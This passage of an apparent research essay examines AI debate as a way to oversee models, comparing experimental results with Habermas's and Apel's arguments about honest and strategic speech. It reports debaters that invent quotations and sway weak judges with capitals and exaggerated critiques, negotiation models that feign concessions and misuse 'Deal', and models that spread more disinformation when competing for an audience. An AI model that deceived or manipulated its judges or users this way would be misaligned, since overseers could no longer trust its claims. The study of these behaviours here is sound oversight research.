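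The relative increases can sound more alarming than the absolute ones. El and Zou report a 14% rise in deceptive marketing for one model, whose share of misleading pitches went from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. The largest change was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In the other model's posts it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though those posts also became more popular. Competing for an audience usually made the models somewhat less truthful, but not always.

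Unlike debaters, these competitors were both pitching the same product. Neither could gain by exposing a fault in it, as the rival firms that Milgrom and Roberts describe could, and the customers saw only the pitches.

### Asking models to agree

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a method in which no model is supposed to win. Several models answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own, usually for a few rounds. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced a version that was more accurate than a single model on six tasks, including arithmetic and choosing chess moves. The final answers were also less likely to contain false claims that the models were unsure of.

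A group of models has an advantage over a single model even without discussion, because the majority can outvote individual mistakes. Kenton and colleagues note that Huang and colleagues found discussion on reasoning tasks did no better than a majority vote among the same number of answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that discussion lowered accuracy in every group tested on CommonSenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. It also reports that discussion did not reliably help groups in which strong models outnumbered weak ones.

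A small calculation shows why discussion might do worse than voting. Suppose three models each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. They will split two to one in favour of the right answer 43.2% of the time, and two to one against it 28.8% of the time. A vote without discussion is right in 64.8% of cases. If the models do discuss the question, and nobody abandons a unanimous answer, the result changes only when the dissenter wins over the other two. If a correct dissenter does this with probability *c* and a mistaken one with probability *w*, the discussion changes accuracy by

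0.288*c* − 0.432*w*.

This is positive only if *c* is more than one and a half times *w*. It isn't enough for the truth to be slightly more persuasive than error, because the dissenter is more often the mistaken one. If each model had an 80% chance of being right, *c* would have to be more than four times *w*.

Carro and colleagues give some reason to doubt that *c* is high enough. After a debate between two opponents, they had panels of three to seven judges discuss the verdict. On panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer, even when the correct minority had been more confident. Once those judges gave in, they could no longer persuade the others. On diverse panels, minorities with the wrong answer gave it up more often. Among the methods of combining several human judges, a weighted vote did best, raising accuracy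 from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

So asking models to agree doesn't reliably improve accuracy, and sometimes reduces it. Habermas would reasonably object that a model that drops a correct answer because two others disagree has not reached an understanding with them. These experiments mostly measure whether the answers converge, not why. They also provide little evidence about training, because researchers instructed the models to take account of each other but did not reward them for it.

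### Where the gains come from

In the hidden-text debates, quotations explain a good part of the gain. When Khan and colleagues had the debaters argue without verified quotations, accuracy fell. When the debaters could show quotations but add nothing of their own, accuracy was much higher than with quotations and arguments together, so their commentary on balance helped the debater who was wrong. If this carried over to the bridge inquiry, the judge might do better to read only the emails the debaters chose and ignore their commentary.

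But even when a judge can check the evidence, she needs someone to direct her to the right part of it. Wen and colleagues gave their raters the entire passage, and the trained model still misled them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likewise attributes many mistakes by judges in human consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. A person with only three minutes to read depends on whoever selects the lines, and an opponent has a reason to select those the first speaker left out.

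Arnesen and colleagues added the features of an opponent one at a time to separate their effects. The figures are averages over models at different stages of training.

| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| Both cases, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| Both cases, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate in which each side could answer the other | 77% |

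Most of the gain came from hearing both sides. Being able to reply added at most two points, and even those may be due to how the debaters were trained, because the first three rows used models trained as consultants. Debates with one turn each, which allowed no replies, were as accurate as debates with two. This fits poorly with the original theory of debate, which relies on refutation, but the reason may be that the debaters were small models and perhaps not very good at it.

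Replies seem to matter more in mathematics. The DeepMind team weakened its judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its assessments to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, accuracy held up best when Alice could answer Bob's critique, second best when she could not, and worst with no critic. With the ordinary judge, her reply made no difference.

It is less clear whether the critic also has to be trained. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training in 2026 by generating many solutions and critiques with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selecting those that did best with a weaker judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the strongest critiques instead of average ones made almost no difference. The DeepMind team, by contrast, found that a critic that did not learn was no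 better than no critic. The results may differ because a solver in real training can find a weakness in a fixed critic and exploit it on every later question, whereas Arcadia Alignment selected solutions separately for each question. Arcadia Alignment's main results also cover only 28 questions, so they could easily have missed a small benefit from better critiques.

The judge's skill relative to the critic's also matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post summarising *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compares five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on code and logic problems. In three pairs, including Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to spotting right answers and wrong ones. In the other two, debate made almost no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than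 the judge at telling whether the solver's answer was correct, since otherwise the judge has little to learn from the critic.

This may explain why results with model judges vary so much. When Carro and colleagues did not first give the judges a mistaken belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance (*p* = .068). Both models already knew most of the answers, so a debater arguing for a wrong answer had many chances to talk them out of a correct belief. Most of the human judges were wrong at the start, so they had much more to gain.

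People may not have learned much from the debates beyond the point in dispute. When Carro and colleagues asked a different group a related question that the debate had not covered, accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after. The researchers describe this as the benefit carrying over to the related question, but the difference was not statistically significant.

None of the three explanations is sufficient alone, because the refutation rate depends on both the opponent finding the flaw and the judge recognising it. Wen and colleagues' experiment was among those without an opponent, which is probably one reason its raters were misled even though they had access to the full text.

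### Accuracy and honesty

A judge can become more accurate without the debaters becoming more honest. Arnesen and colleagues assigned one debater in every pair the wrong answer. Even if their judge had been right every time, half of the debaters would have argued for something false, and training would have made them better at doing so.

Alice gave fewer wrong answers after training. She chose those answers herself, so her higher accuracy is closer to honesty. But the team scored only her final answer, which she could get right through faulty reasoning. In the debates she still relied on mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

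In their post about the experiment, the team compare Bob to a defence attorney and accept that he may lie, because they discard his critiques after training and keep only Alice's first answer. When the judge was weaker, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, accused her of misreading the problem and put his claims in capital letters. These tactics easily swayed the judge. In one version, the team instructed both debaters to mislead. Bob kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts became less reliable, but Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

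To test whether Bob could tell which solutions were correct, the team trained him separately, with access to the correct answers. He learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for that alone, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Learning to recognise a correct solution was evidently easier for the model than learning to convince the judge that it was correct. This doesn't prove that the Bob who attacked correct solutions in the debates recognised them as correct, but it makes it less likely that he attacked them because he couldn't tell.

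Honesty may also have contributed to some of the gains in accuracy. Khan and colleagues noticed that their debaters often conceded when defending a wrong answer, so they adjusted the instructions and chose plausible wrong answers to reduce this. They point out, as do Kenton and colleagues, that their models had already been trained to be honest, among other things. Some of the advantage of arguing for the truth could therefore exist because the models were reluctant to lie or unpractised at it. If so, it might shrink as training to win removes that reluctance, as it removed Bob's readiness to concede. Arnesen and colleagues found that accuracy rose as their debaters improved, which is somewhat reassuring, but they trained a small model for only two rounds of self-play.

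## Does arguing to win depend on norms of honest communication?

Arguing to win depends on norms of honest communication, but mostly on other people keeping them. Bob's invented quotations from Alice's solution swayed the weakened judge because it took them for real ones. Habermas concludes more broadly from such deceptions that communicative use is the original use of language and that strategic use is parasitic on it. If he is right, two debaters trained to win rely on a practice of honest communication that neither of them takes part in.

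### The argument in steps

Habermas assumed this priority in a 1976 essay and put off the proof, as Plot (2009) points out in *Communicative Action's Democratic Deficit*. He attempted the proof in the first volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action*. He needed it because he wanted to explain what reaching an understanding is by studying speech, and people also use speech to manipulate each other. If manipulation were an equally basic use, speech would be a poor model for communicative action. His argument has roughly six steps.

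1. A speaker who acts strategically wants some effect on the hearer beyond having the utterance understood and accepted.
2. Speech produces that effect only if the hearer first understands the utterance and takes it as the act it appears to be, such as a report or an order.
3. The speaker would spoil the effect by admitting to it.
4. So the speaker has to let the hearer believe that they are simply communicating.
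5. The hearer can believe this only because people ordinarily do use speech to reach an understanding.
6. The communicative use is therefore the original one, and the strategic use is parasitic on it.

Habermas leaves the fifth step largely unstated, but he needs it to get to the sixth. In one of his examples, a host tells a story late in the evening to keep a guest from leaving, and the guest stays because he thinks he is just being told a story. In another, a commander orders an attack to send his own troops into a trap, and the troops advance because they think it is an ordinary order.

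The misleading quotation in the bridge debate fits the first five steps well. The debater arguing that "she knew" wants the judge's vote. Quoting "I have looked at the photos of the crack" helps to win that vote only if the judge reads the line as evidence about the bridge. The debater can't reveal its reason for ending the quotation there, which is that the next line suggests the crack is in an access road. The quotation misleads the judge because people who quote an email to answer a question normally include the part that matters.

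### Why trust does not prove priority

The first five steps support the claim that deception needs trust, but the sixth, about which use of language is basic, doesn't follow from them. In poker, a bluff works only because a large bet usually means a good hand, so bluffing needs honest betting. But a player who never bluffed would win little with good hands, because everyone would fold when he bet. Bluffs and honest bets depend on each other, and neither is more basic.

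Allen Wood (1985), in *Habermas' Defense of Rationalism*, traced the difficulty to the word "understanding". The German *Verständigung* can mean making oneself understood or coming to an agreement. The commander's troops have to know what he is telling them to do, but they don't have to reach a shared conviction with him. Habermas could reply that they must also accept the order as genuine, which is true, but accepting it doesn't give them and the commander a common aim. Roman similarly objects that Habermas doesn't explain how he gets from the fact that people share a language to the claim that agreement is its purpose.

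The second step has exceptions too. Steinhoff notes on page 57 that someone can intimidate a stranger by shouting in a language the stranger doesn't know, perhaps even more than in one he does. Roman imagines a teacher who shouts "Be quiet!" so that colleagues in the next rooms will think he has his class under control. His tone may impress them even if they can't make out a word.

One can't save the second step by answering that any sufficiently impressive noise would do for these people, so they aren't really using language. That answer would work if debaters won only by what their words mean, but long critiques and capital letters swayed the judges in the DeepMind experiment, somewhat as the teacher's tone impressed his colleagues.

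Steinhoff's more damaging objection (pp. 57–58) is to the fifth step. A deceiver relies on the audience's *belief* that he is arguing in good faith, and people can believe this when nobody is. A small calculation shows how inaccurate this belief can be.

Suppose a debater says that the photos show the bridge. Before hearing this, the judge thinks the bridge and the access road equally likely. Debaters always say "the bridge" when it is true, and a share λ of them say it when it is false. The judge should then believe the statement with probability

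1 / (1 + λ).

If no debater lies, the judge can be certain that a debater's claim is true. If a quarter of them lie when the truth is against them, she should be 80% confident, and if all of them do, she should be 50% confident, as she was before she heard the claim. So lies become less persuasive as more debaters tell them, and useless once all of them do, and the parasitism thesis is right about that much. But if all the debaters would lie and the judge thinks only a quarter would, she will be 80% confident, and the lie will succeed even though none of the debaters is honest.

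Her mistaken belief probably came from dealing with people who usually told her the truth. If she later learned how often the debaters had deceived her, she would lower her confidence. Deception therefore depends immediately on trust, but on actual honesty only over the longer run. This dependence on honesty is causal and can be weak or slow, whereas Habermas wanted a stronger connection.

### Does the strategic use have to serve the communicative one?

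Habermas also supports the sixth step by describing strategic speech as ordinary speech used for someone's success. Steinhoff doubts that this would give ordinary speech any priority (p. 56). A heart surgeon needs someone to anaesthetise the patient and is helped by someone mopping the surgeon's forehead, but nobody concludes that mopping foreheads has priority over surgery.

He then uses the criterion against Habermas (pp. 59–60). People who don't yet share enough assumptions to speak plainly may begin with hints and leave the listener to work out what they want. Habermas calls these hints strategic elements and says they remain subordinate to the aim of reaching understanding. But if a use of language is original whenever another use subordinates it, hinting would be more original than plain speech. Habermas answers that the conversation as a whole still follows the presuppositions of communicative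 action. That may well be so, but then either use can be subordinated to the other, so subordination doesn't show which came first.

The third step, that the speaker must hide the further effect, looks convincing partly because of Habermas's examples. Plot observes that Habermas illustrates perlocutionary effects with frightening, misleading, infuriating and humiliating people, but Austin's category also includes encouraging and consoling them. A friend can say "I'm telling you this to cheer you up" and still cheer you up. Roman adds that, for Austin, speakers often produce such effects unintentionally, and may do so to serve a cause rather than themselves.

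Habermas softened his position in *Some Further Clarifications of the Concept of Communicative Rationality*, a 1996 essay that distinguished three kinds of effects a speaker can have. Some follow from what was said, as when someone carries out an order. Others depend on the circumstances, as when a piece of news delights one person and startles another. Only the third kind requires concealment, because the speaker can't achieve it if the hearer notices the attempt.

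We can therefore test a debater's move by asking whether it would still work if the judge saw how it worked. Pointing to the line about the access road passes, because it works even if the judge knows that the debater wants her to read that line, but stopping just before the line fails. So wanting to persuade is not in itself manipulation, even though it is the debater's only aim.

Plot would go further and abandon the division between strategic and communicative action. A candidate in an election wants power, but in a democracy she gets it by reaching an understanding with a majority. Understanding is both a means and an end for her, and Habermas's scheme has no place for that. The example is a good objection to the scheme, but the debater is less like the candidate than it might seem. The candidate presumably wants her programme to prevail, so convincing people of it gains her something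 even if she loses, whereas a debater that convinced the judge but lost the vote through a clerical error would gain nothing.

Plot also objects that Habermas takes a two-person conversation as his model. Following the sociologist Georg Simmel, Plot argues that a third person changes the relationship, because no one member is then wholly responsible for what an utterance comes to mean. AI debate always has a third party, the judge. One debater may ask the other where the inspector took the photos, and the opponent may answer correctly, while both are trying only to persuade the judge. Habermas briefly acknowledges that a speech act can be communicative towards the person addressed and strategic in its effect on someone else. But he treats this as a complication, whereas in a debate it happens at every turn.

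### When the judge knows that both debaters want to win

The argument is weakest when nobody hides the strategy. Suppose the people running the bridge inquiry explain the reward and the coin toss to the judge at the start. Since she then knows the debaters' general aim, the third and fourth steps no longer apply to it, although they may still apply to a particular trick. Yet she can still learn from the debate. Steinhoff mentions seduction (p. 58) as a game in which the other person can see clearly what is going on and still be won over.

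Habermas answered, in a passage Steinhoff quotes on the same page, that openly strategic speech acts are "illocutionarily weakened", but that people can understand them only because the words have a meaning that comes from an earlier use aimed at understanding. The 1996 essay illustrates this with the threat "If you don't give Peter the money I'll inform your superior." The person threatened can reply, as he might to any announcement, that the speaker doesn't mean it or knows nothing damaging. But he can also reply that his superior has known for a long time, which explains why the threat won't work without disputing anything the speaker claimed.

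Habermas wrote that in strategic dealings in general, people observe one another as opponents. They may assume that the other side acts on what it believes, but nobody accepts a statement because the speaker vouches for it. Each side says things from which the other is meant to draw its own conclusions. In his example, the Cuban missile crisis, words alone could not convince the Soviet side that the Americans were serious, so it took a shot across the bows of Soviet ships. Such opponents still rely on communicative action only for their shared knowledge of a language, which they learned by using it communicatively.

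This is a considerable retreat from Habermas's 1981 position that a deceiver needs the hearer's trust in the conversation they are having. By 1996 he claimed only that an open strategist needs a language that has been used communicatively in the past. Steinhoff doubts even this past use (pp. 58–59). He quotes Habermas's admission that children first learn demands as bare commands backed by sanctions. And a mother who holds up a bottle and says "here's the bottle" is hardly inviting her two-year-old to examine her claims to truth and sincerity.

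The mother does have to say "bottle" mostly when there is a bottle, though, because a child could hardly learn the word from someone who used it at random. So learning a language probably requires speakers who are usually accurate, but it doesn't obviously require them to seek agreement. Steinhoff adds that dependence on the past is a poor guide to what is basic, since people must eat before they can speak, yet few would call speech parasitic on eating.

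The 1996 essay also widened communicative action. Someone who says "I will sign the contract tomorrow in Tokyo" is asking her listener only to believe that she means it and can get there in time, not to agree that she should sign. Habermas now counted this as communicative action in a weak sense, as long as neither party tries to deceive the other. In the strong sense, they also recognise norms that bind them both. As Roman explains, Habermas therefore stopped counting simple announcements and plain commands as strategic action, except for commands that demand pure submission.

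The debaters don't meet even the weak standard, since their reward doesn't rule out deceit. But their open strategy depends on honest communication from the people running the inquiry, who do meet the standard when they explain the rules. The judge can know that the debaters' strategy is open only by believing what these people tell her about the training and the coin toss. If they had secretly rewarded both debaters for protecting the inspector, she would be wrong about what kind of contest she was watching.

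Habermas's account of strategic speech also fits the debate only in part. It fits the debater's assurances, such as "I am certain that she knew", which give the judge no information. Roman's discussion of authority helps to explain why. He borrows Austin's example of a captain who orders a sailor to gather wood. The sailor must obey before a shipwreck, but may feel free to refuse once they are on a desert island, because the order's force came from the captain's position. A debater has no position that would give its assurances weight. The judge has reason to rely on the software, however, so the mark it puts beside a genuine quotation carries weight.

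But when the opponent shows her the next line, the judge gains a reason of her own, and she doesn't have to read a signal about the opponent's intentions, as the Soviet side did in 1962. Habermas connects reasons that hold for everybody with the search for agreement, and openly strategic speech with guesses about the other side. A debater that wins by a sound argument fits neither pairing, because it gives such reasons in order to win. This looks like a gap in his scheme, and it isn't evidence that the debater was seeking agreement.

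James Johnson (1991), in *Habermas on Strategic and Communicative Action*, objected more generally that Habermas's idea of strategic action is too narrow and that he doesn't adequately explain what makes communicative action binding. The contractor and the bridge owner in Crawford and Sobel's model support the first objection. Because their interests overlap, they can exchange rough but credible information without any commitment to honesty. A defender of Habermas could point out that a debater's words alone, unlike the contractor's, carry no information. But the judge can rely on evidence she can check, which doesn't require goodwill from either debater.

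### Apel's attempt to rescue the thesis

The philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who worked closely with Habermas for decades, thought that openly strategic speech was a counterexample to the parasitism argument as it stood. In *Openly Strategic Uses of Language* (1999), he accepted that deceivers rely on communicative speech because they pretend to engage in it. But a negotiator who openly threatens to walk out isn't pretending, so the argument gives no reason to think he relies on it too. If the priority of communicative speech depends on this pretence, it holds only over concealed strategic speech.

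Apel looked for the priority of communicative over strategic action in argument itself. A sceptic might ask whether bargaining and threats are as basic as reasoned discussion. If she asks seriously, she wants reasons, and being paid to drop the question would not satisfy her. She has therefore already accepted the norms of argument, and arguing against them would contradict what she is doing. Apel called this a performative contradiction, a simple example of which is saying "I am not saying anything".

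This argument applies to different people than Habermas's does. In the bridge inquiry, it applies to anyone who sincerely asks whether the verdict is true, such as the judge or the engineer. It doesn't apply to a negotiator while he is only negotiating, but it does if he stops to ask whether his conduct is justified. It doesn't apply to the debaters either, because although they produce arguments about the crack, nothing in their reward makes them ask whether those arguments are good for anything but winning. Training would even favour a sentence professing loyalty to the norms of argument if that sentence won votes.

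Steinhoff rejects Apel's project of giving norms of honest communication a final justification. Even if Apel is right, he has shown only what people commit themselves to when they seriously look for the truth, not that everyone who makes an argument is looking for it.

### What a witness gains by evading a question

The dispute so far has relied on invented examples. In *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) tried to measure how much a speaker gains or loses by departing from cooperative norms when the other side wants the opposite result. They took the norms from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as needed.

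Zheng and colleagues open with an example in which a lawyer asks a flight attendant whether she falsified an incident report. She answers that, to her knowledge, a colleague once "corrected" one. A listener who expects her to cooperate assumes that this is somehow relevant and hears a denial, while one who remembers what she stands to lose notices that she hasn't denied anything. Zheng and colleagues count the answer as a partial gain for her, but a temporary one because the lawyer may still expose an inconsistency.

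The researchers collected 3,325 pairs of questions and answers from cross-examinations in the trials of the West Memphis Three in 1994, O. J. Simpson in 1995 and the Enron executives in 2006. They chose American criminal trials because one side wins and the other loses. Their method adapts a theory in which a third party, the "jury", judges how far each contribution advances the speaker's goal, so it resembles AI debate. People annotated part of the collection, and the researchers used the annotations to calculate a benefit and a penalty for each answer, and a running balance.

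One exchange from the West Memphis trials closely resembles the misleading email. The prosecutor asked Richard Ofshe, a defence expert on police coercion, how many states and how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. Ofshe replied that no state ever had. When the prosecutor asked again about courts, Ofshe mentioned a case in which a court had rejected a line of testimony related to his. His first answer could be true and still leave a false impression, and he gave the fuller answer only after the opposing lawyer pressed him.

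The scores predicted the outcomes of exchanges well, though not perfectly. This supports the idea that observers can estimate what a speaker loses and gains by being evasive. It also suggests why a debater might behave well most of the time. Zheng and colleagues point out that a speaker in a hostile setting can gain credibility by appearing cooperative. A debater could answer nine questions fully so that the judge would not look closely at the tenth answer.

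The scores reflect how the answers struck annotators, and a real jury might have reacted differently. About 61% of the question-and-answer pairs come from the Simpson trial, and the witnesses in such famous cases were probably better prepared than most. A more basic limitation for the parasitism thesis is that the study compares individual answers, all given in courts that expect witnesses to tell the truth and answer the question. It can estimate how much a single breach of these norms helps or hurts while they are in force, but not how well evasion would work if no one expected a relevant answer, which is the situation in which Habermas thinks it would fail.

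Zheng and colleagues also asked language models to assess the same dialogues. Larger models came closer to the human annotators, but models with additional training in reasoning often did worse, especially at recognising how an answer had hurt the speaker's case. GPT-4o recognised that the flight attendant was being uncooperative but wrongly concluded that her answer had damaged her case. The researchers hadn't trained any of the models for the task, and later models may be better at it. A judge in AI debate needs something like this ability, because it has to notice when a debater avoids a question and what the debater gains from it.

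### Three ways the bridge debate depends on honesty

The bridge debate depends on norms of honest communication through the judge, the rule about quotations, and the human text from which the debaters learned to argue. The dependence through the judge is partly conceptual, while the other two are purely causal.

Arguing to win requires the idea of a judge who responds to reasons. To argue is to offer something as a reason, which makes no sense unless somebody could take it as one and accept or reject the claim because of it. If the judge tossed a coin or sold her vote, one debater would still win, but not by arguing. Whether the actual judge responds to reasons is a question of fact. If she votes for whoever writes more, the debate only looks like an argument.

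The judge doesn't have to think either debater is sincere. Jonathan Culler made this point against Habermas in *Communicative Competence and Normative Force* (1985), using the instructions for a word-processing program as an example. Readers expect the instructions to be correct, but have little need to imagine a sincere speaker behind them. Habermas might reply that the company vouches for its manual, so a customer with a complaint knows whom to ask for reasons. Nobody vouches for a debater's comments in this way. The judge can treat them as claims to test without deciding whether the debater is sincere, and the opponent will usually test them.

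This also answers Roman's objection that Habermas adds demands to assertion that don't belong to it. Roman argues that a person can assert something without knowing precisely why he believes it and without wanting it criticised. That seems right about assertion in general. In a debate, however, a claim is open to criticism whether or not the debater who made it wants this, because another debater is rewarded for criticising it.

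Two debaters could argue without the quotation rule, as people did long before software could check quotations, though Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they took verified quotations away. The rule also doesn't require the debaters to accept any norm. If the software works, a debater can't pass off an invented line as genuine, much as a chess program can't move a rook diagonally.

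But the rule is useful only because the people who wrote the file were honest too. The software can confirm that the engineer wrote "I have looked at the photos of the crack", but not that she had looked at them. The judge may reasonably believe that she had, because she was writing six days before the opening, apparently to get on with her work, and had no inquiry to impress. Most of the file was presumably written by inspectors and engineers telling each other things they needed to know, so the debaters are competing over a record that other people produced by communicating. If those people had all been protecting themselves, the judge would be reading excuses, however accurately the debaters quoted them.

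This too is a causal dependence, and its strength varies from case to case. A debate about a measurement that the judge could repeat would depend less on norms of honest communication. The debate about prime numbers doesn't depend on them at all, since 901 is 17 times 53 regardless of who says it.

Today's language models learned to argue from human writing before anyone rewarded them for winning. This is why Monti calls their ability to make validity claims derivative. Some of that writing was honest and some was advertising, propaganda or legal pleading, and nobody knows how much of a debater's skill comes from the honest part. But even advertisements mostly use words in their usual senses, so the models probably learned what words mean from people who were usually accurate.

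A model that learns to argue from human text need not also adopt norms of honest communication, just as a swindler may have learned arithmetic from a scrupulous teacher. Bob's early readiness to concede may have come from human text or from later training in honesty, but rewarding him for winning removed most of it and left him able to argue. Human text is also not conceptually necessary for arguing to win, unless agents that compete from the start could never develop a language, which is partly an experimental question.

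In his reply to Skjei, Habermas said that deception relies on a structure that exists whatever the deceiver intends. He was largely right, so a debater's reliance on that structure can't reveal what the debater is committed to. A shoplifter needs shops, and shops survive because most customers pay, but that doesn't mean the shoplifter believes in paying. Similarly, a debater may need an honest judge, honest organisers and a mostly honest file to succeed, while following no norm of honesty itself.

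Someone therefore has to maintain these norms, because the reward does not. The file may be the hardest part to protect. Suppose that the inspection reports for the next bridge are written by language models that were rewarded in training for reassuring readers. If they report "no crack" whether or not there is one, λ is 1 and the report should leave a judge as uncertain as she was before, even though the software would still certify every quotation from it as genuine.

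## Can a shared language arise or last among agents that only compete?

A shared language probably can't arise among agents that only compete, because at least one side always gains by making its signals unreliable. A language the agents already speak can survive competitive training, but it seems to need something outside the contest to stabilize it. Experiments on these two questions come closest to testing whether arguing to win depends on honest communication.

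### Why people keep to a language

The philosopher David Lewis gave an account of linguistic convention in his 1969 book *Convention* that still shapes the debate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). For Lewis, a convention is a regular way of acting that solves a coordination problem and could have been different. North Americans drive on the right because they expect each other to, though the left would work as well. A convention can arise without an agreement, which matters for language because people without a language could hardly have agreed to call a cow a cow.

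The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* explains how Lewis applied his theory of convention to speech. A community uses a language when its members are truthful and trusting in it, meaning that they say a sentence only if they believe what it means in that language, and they believe what others say. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise Lewis's 1975 version, in which "a common interest in communication" sustains the convention. One of his conditions is that people generally prefer that everyone conform, rather than almost everyone.

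A speaker and a hearer with exactly opposed interests can't meet that condition. If the hearer's trust benefits one of them, it harms the other, so either the hearer would rather stop trusting or the speaker would rather lie. Suppose one player hides a coin in one hand and says "ba" or "du", and the other wins by guessing which hand holds it. If "ba" came to mean the left hand, the hider would start saying it when the coin was in the right. The guesser would learn to reverse it, the hider would switch back, and neither sound would keep a meaning for long.

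Noam Chomsky and Donald Davidson, among others, reject Lewis's account and argue that convention does not help explain language. But the argument about the coin assumes only that players drop a signal, or change how they use it, when it leaves them worse off.

### Agents that start without words

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of small neural networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own hidden values for the three items, so the best division depended on information that neither had alone. A pair that ran out of turns without a deal got nothing. Some pairs could send each other strings of symbols, which had no meaning at the start. Self-interested agents earned the value of their own share, while "prosocial" agents earned the combined value of both shares.

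The table shows how much of the best possible joint reward the pairs obtained on average.

| Type of agent | No way to communicate | Symbols only |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 77% | 75% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% |

The symbols did not help the self-interested agents, which mostly repeated a single symbol whatever the items were. To test whether the messages carried information, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the agents' hidden values from them. It predicted the second agent's values correctly 81% of the time for prosocial pairs and 25% for self-interested ones, compared with 20% expected from messages with no content. It could predict little about the first agent's values in either case. In the prosocial pairs, one agent had evidently become the speaker and the other the listener.

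Self-interested agents did negotiate successfully when they could see each other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. With both proposals and symbols, they reached 87%. The verified quotations in the bridge debate have a similar advantage over the debaters' comments.

Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge, which slightly overstates their result, because their self-interested agents were not pure competitors (a deal could benefit both) and a small network may simply fail to find a useful code. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues therefore varied the amount of conflict in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021). In their game, a sender knows its target on a circle and sends a message to a receiver, which then picks a point. The receiver's target lies at a fixed angle *b* from the sender's, and each agent's loss is the distance between the chosen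 point and its own target.

If the message says nothing, the chosen point misses each target by 90° on average, a total loss of 180°. If the receiver knows where the targets are and picks a point between them, the two losses add up to *b*. Communication can therefore save the pair

180° − *b*.

When *b* is 0°, the agents want the same thing and can avoid all loss. At 180° the game is constant-sum, meaning that their two losses always add up to the same total, so they cannot reduce it.

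Noukhovitch and colleagues found that agents did learn to communicate when they were in partial conflict. They communicated less as *b* grew, hardly at all by 120°, and not at all at 180°. At 120°, communication could still have reduced the pair's combined error by 60°. But a receiver that learned the sender's target would go straight to its own, leaving the sender 120° off, which is worse than the 90° it could expect from sending nonsense. So communication has to benefit the sender as well as the pair overall.

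Noukhovitch and colleagues draw the same lesson from Cao's game, that communication emerges only when both agents benefit. They found that one agent in the game had learned to hide its proposals, but competing agents did communicate after a slight change to the rules. They also distinguish communication from manipulation, in which a message influences the receiver in a way that harms it. Without that distinction, any message that changed the receiver's choice might look like successful communication.

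*On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) found that a language developed faster between two cooperating teammates when their team had a rival. However, one team could improve without the other doing worse, and Noukhovitch and colleagues object that the teams were not really competing. Rivalry may well give teammates more reason to understand each other, but this doesn't help two debaters who have no teammates.

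### Agents that already speak English

Language models already know a language when they learn to debate, so for them the question is whether it lasts. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and colleagues trained models to negotiate using 5,808 human dialogues about dividing books, hats and balls. The models first imitated people and then practised against each other for points.

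When both sides learned from this practice, they drifted away from human language. The team therefore trained only one side and kept the other fixed as a model that imitated people. After every four updates aimed at winning points, they gave the learner one update on human dialogues. With both precautions, the drift was small. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts human messages, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and nearly all the new sentences the researchers examined were fluent.

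The models kept writing fluent, ordinary sentences but became less honest about what they valued. In one negotiation, the hats were worth 5 points each to the model, and the books and the ball were worth nothing. It asked for everything except the ball. When its human partner refused, it gave up the books as if this were a concession, a trick nobody had programmed. It got both hats and a perfect score, while its partner got 6 out of 10.

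Sometimes the change affected how a word was used. The strongest models often began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a different offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people in the original dialogues rarely kept negotiating after those words, so the models had learned that saying them made an offer more likely to be accepted. Human partners found this frustrating. These models reached agreement with people in 57% of negotiations, compared with 77% for models that only imitated people. If everyone used "Deal" this way, it would soon stop signalling agreement, just as lies become useless when all debaters tell them.

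Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested GPT-3.5 on the same game. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the dialogues with above-average scores. When each copy earned only its own points, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 out of 10. Against people it rose from 0.8 to 4.9, so the model's English evidently still worked outside self-play, even though both copies had been learning.

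The share of messages containing a lie or another inconsistency, such as an impossible offer or a proposal that contradicts an agreement, fell from 27% to 6%. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that mostly honest messages are a reasonable strategy even when interests partly conflict. They may be right, but much of the improvement was probably in competence rather than honesty, since before training GPT-3.5 reached a valid deal with itself in only 6.8% of games.

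The researchers also tried a zero-sum version, in which each copy's score was its own points minus the other's. Few games ended in a deal that could serve as training data, so the researchers kept tied deals too. The copies got better at reaching deals with each other but not with GPT-4, and in preliminary trials they failed to reach a deal with people about 95% of the time.

Each player is supposed to finish by listing the items it will take, and the deal is valid if the two lists add up to the whole pool. The copies had learned an odd code in which each listed what the *other* player should take. Suppose the pool is three books and two hats, and the first player is to get the books. It lists two hats, its copy lists three books, and the deal is valid. A human in the copy's place would correctly list two hats, so the lists would total four hats and no books, and both players would get nothing.

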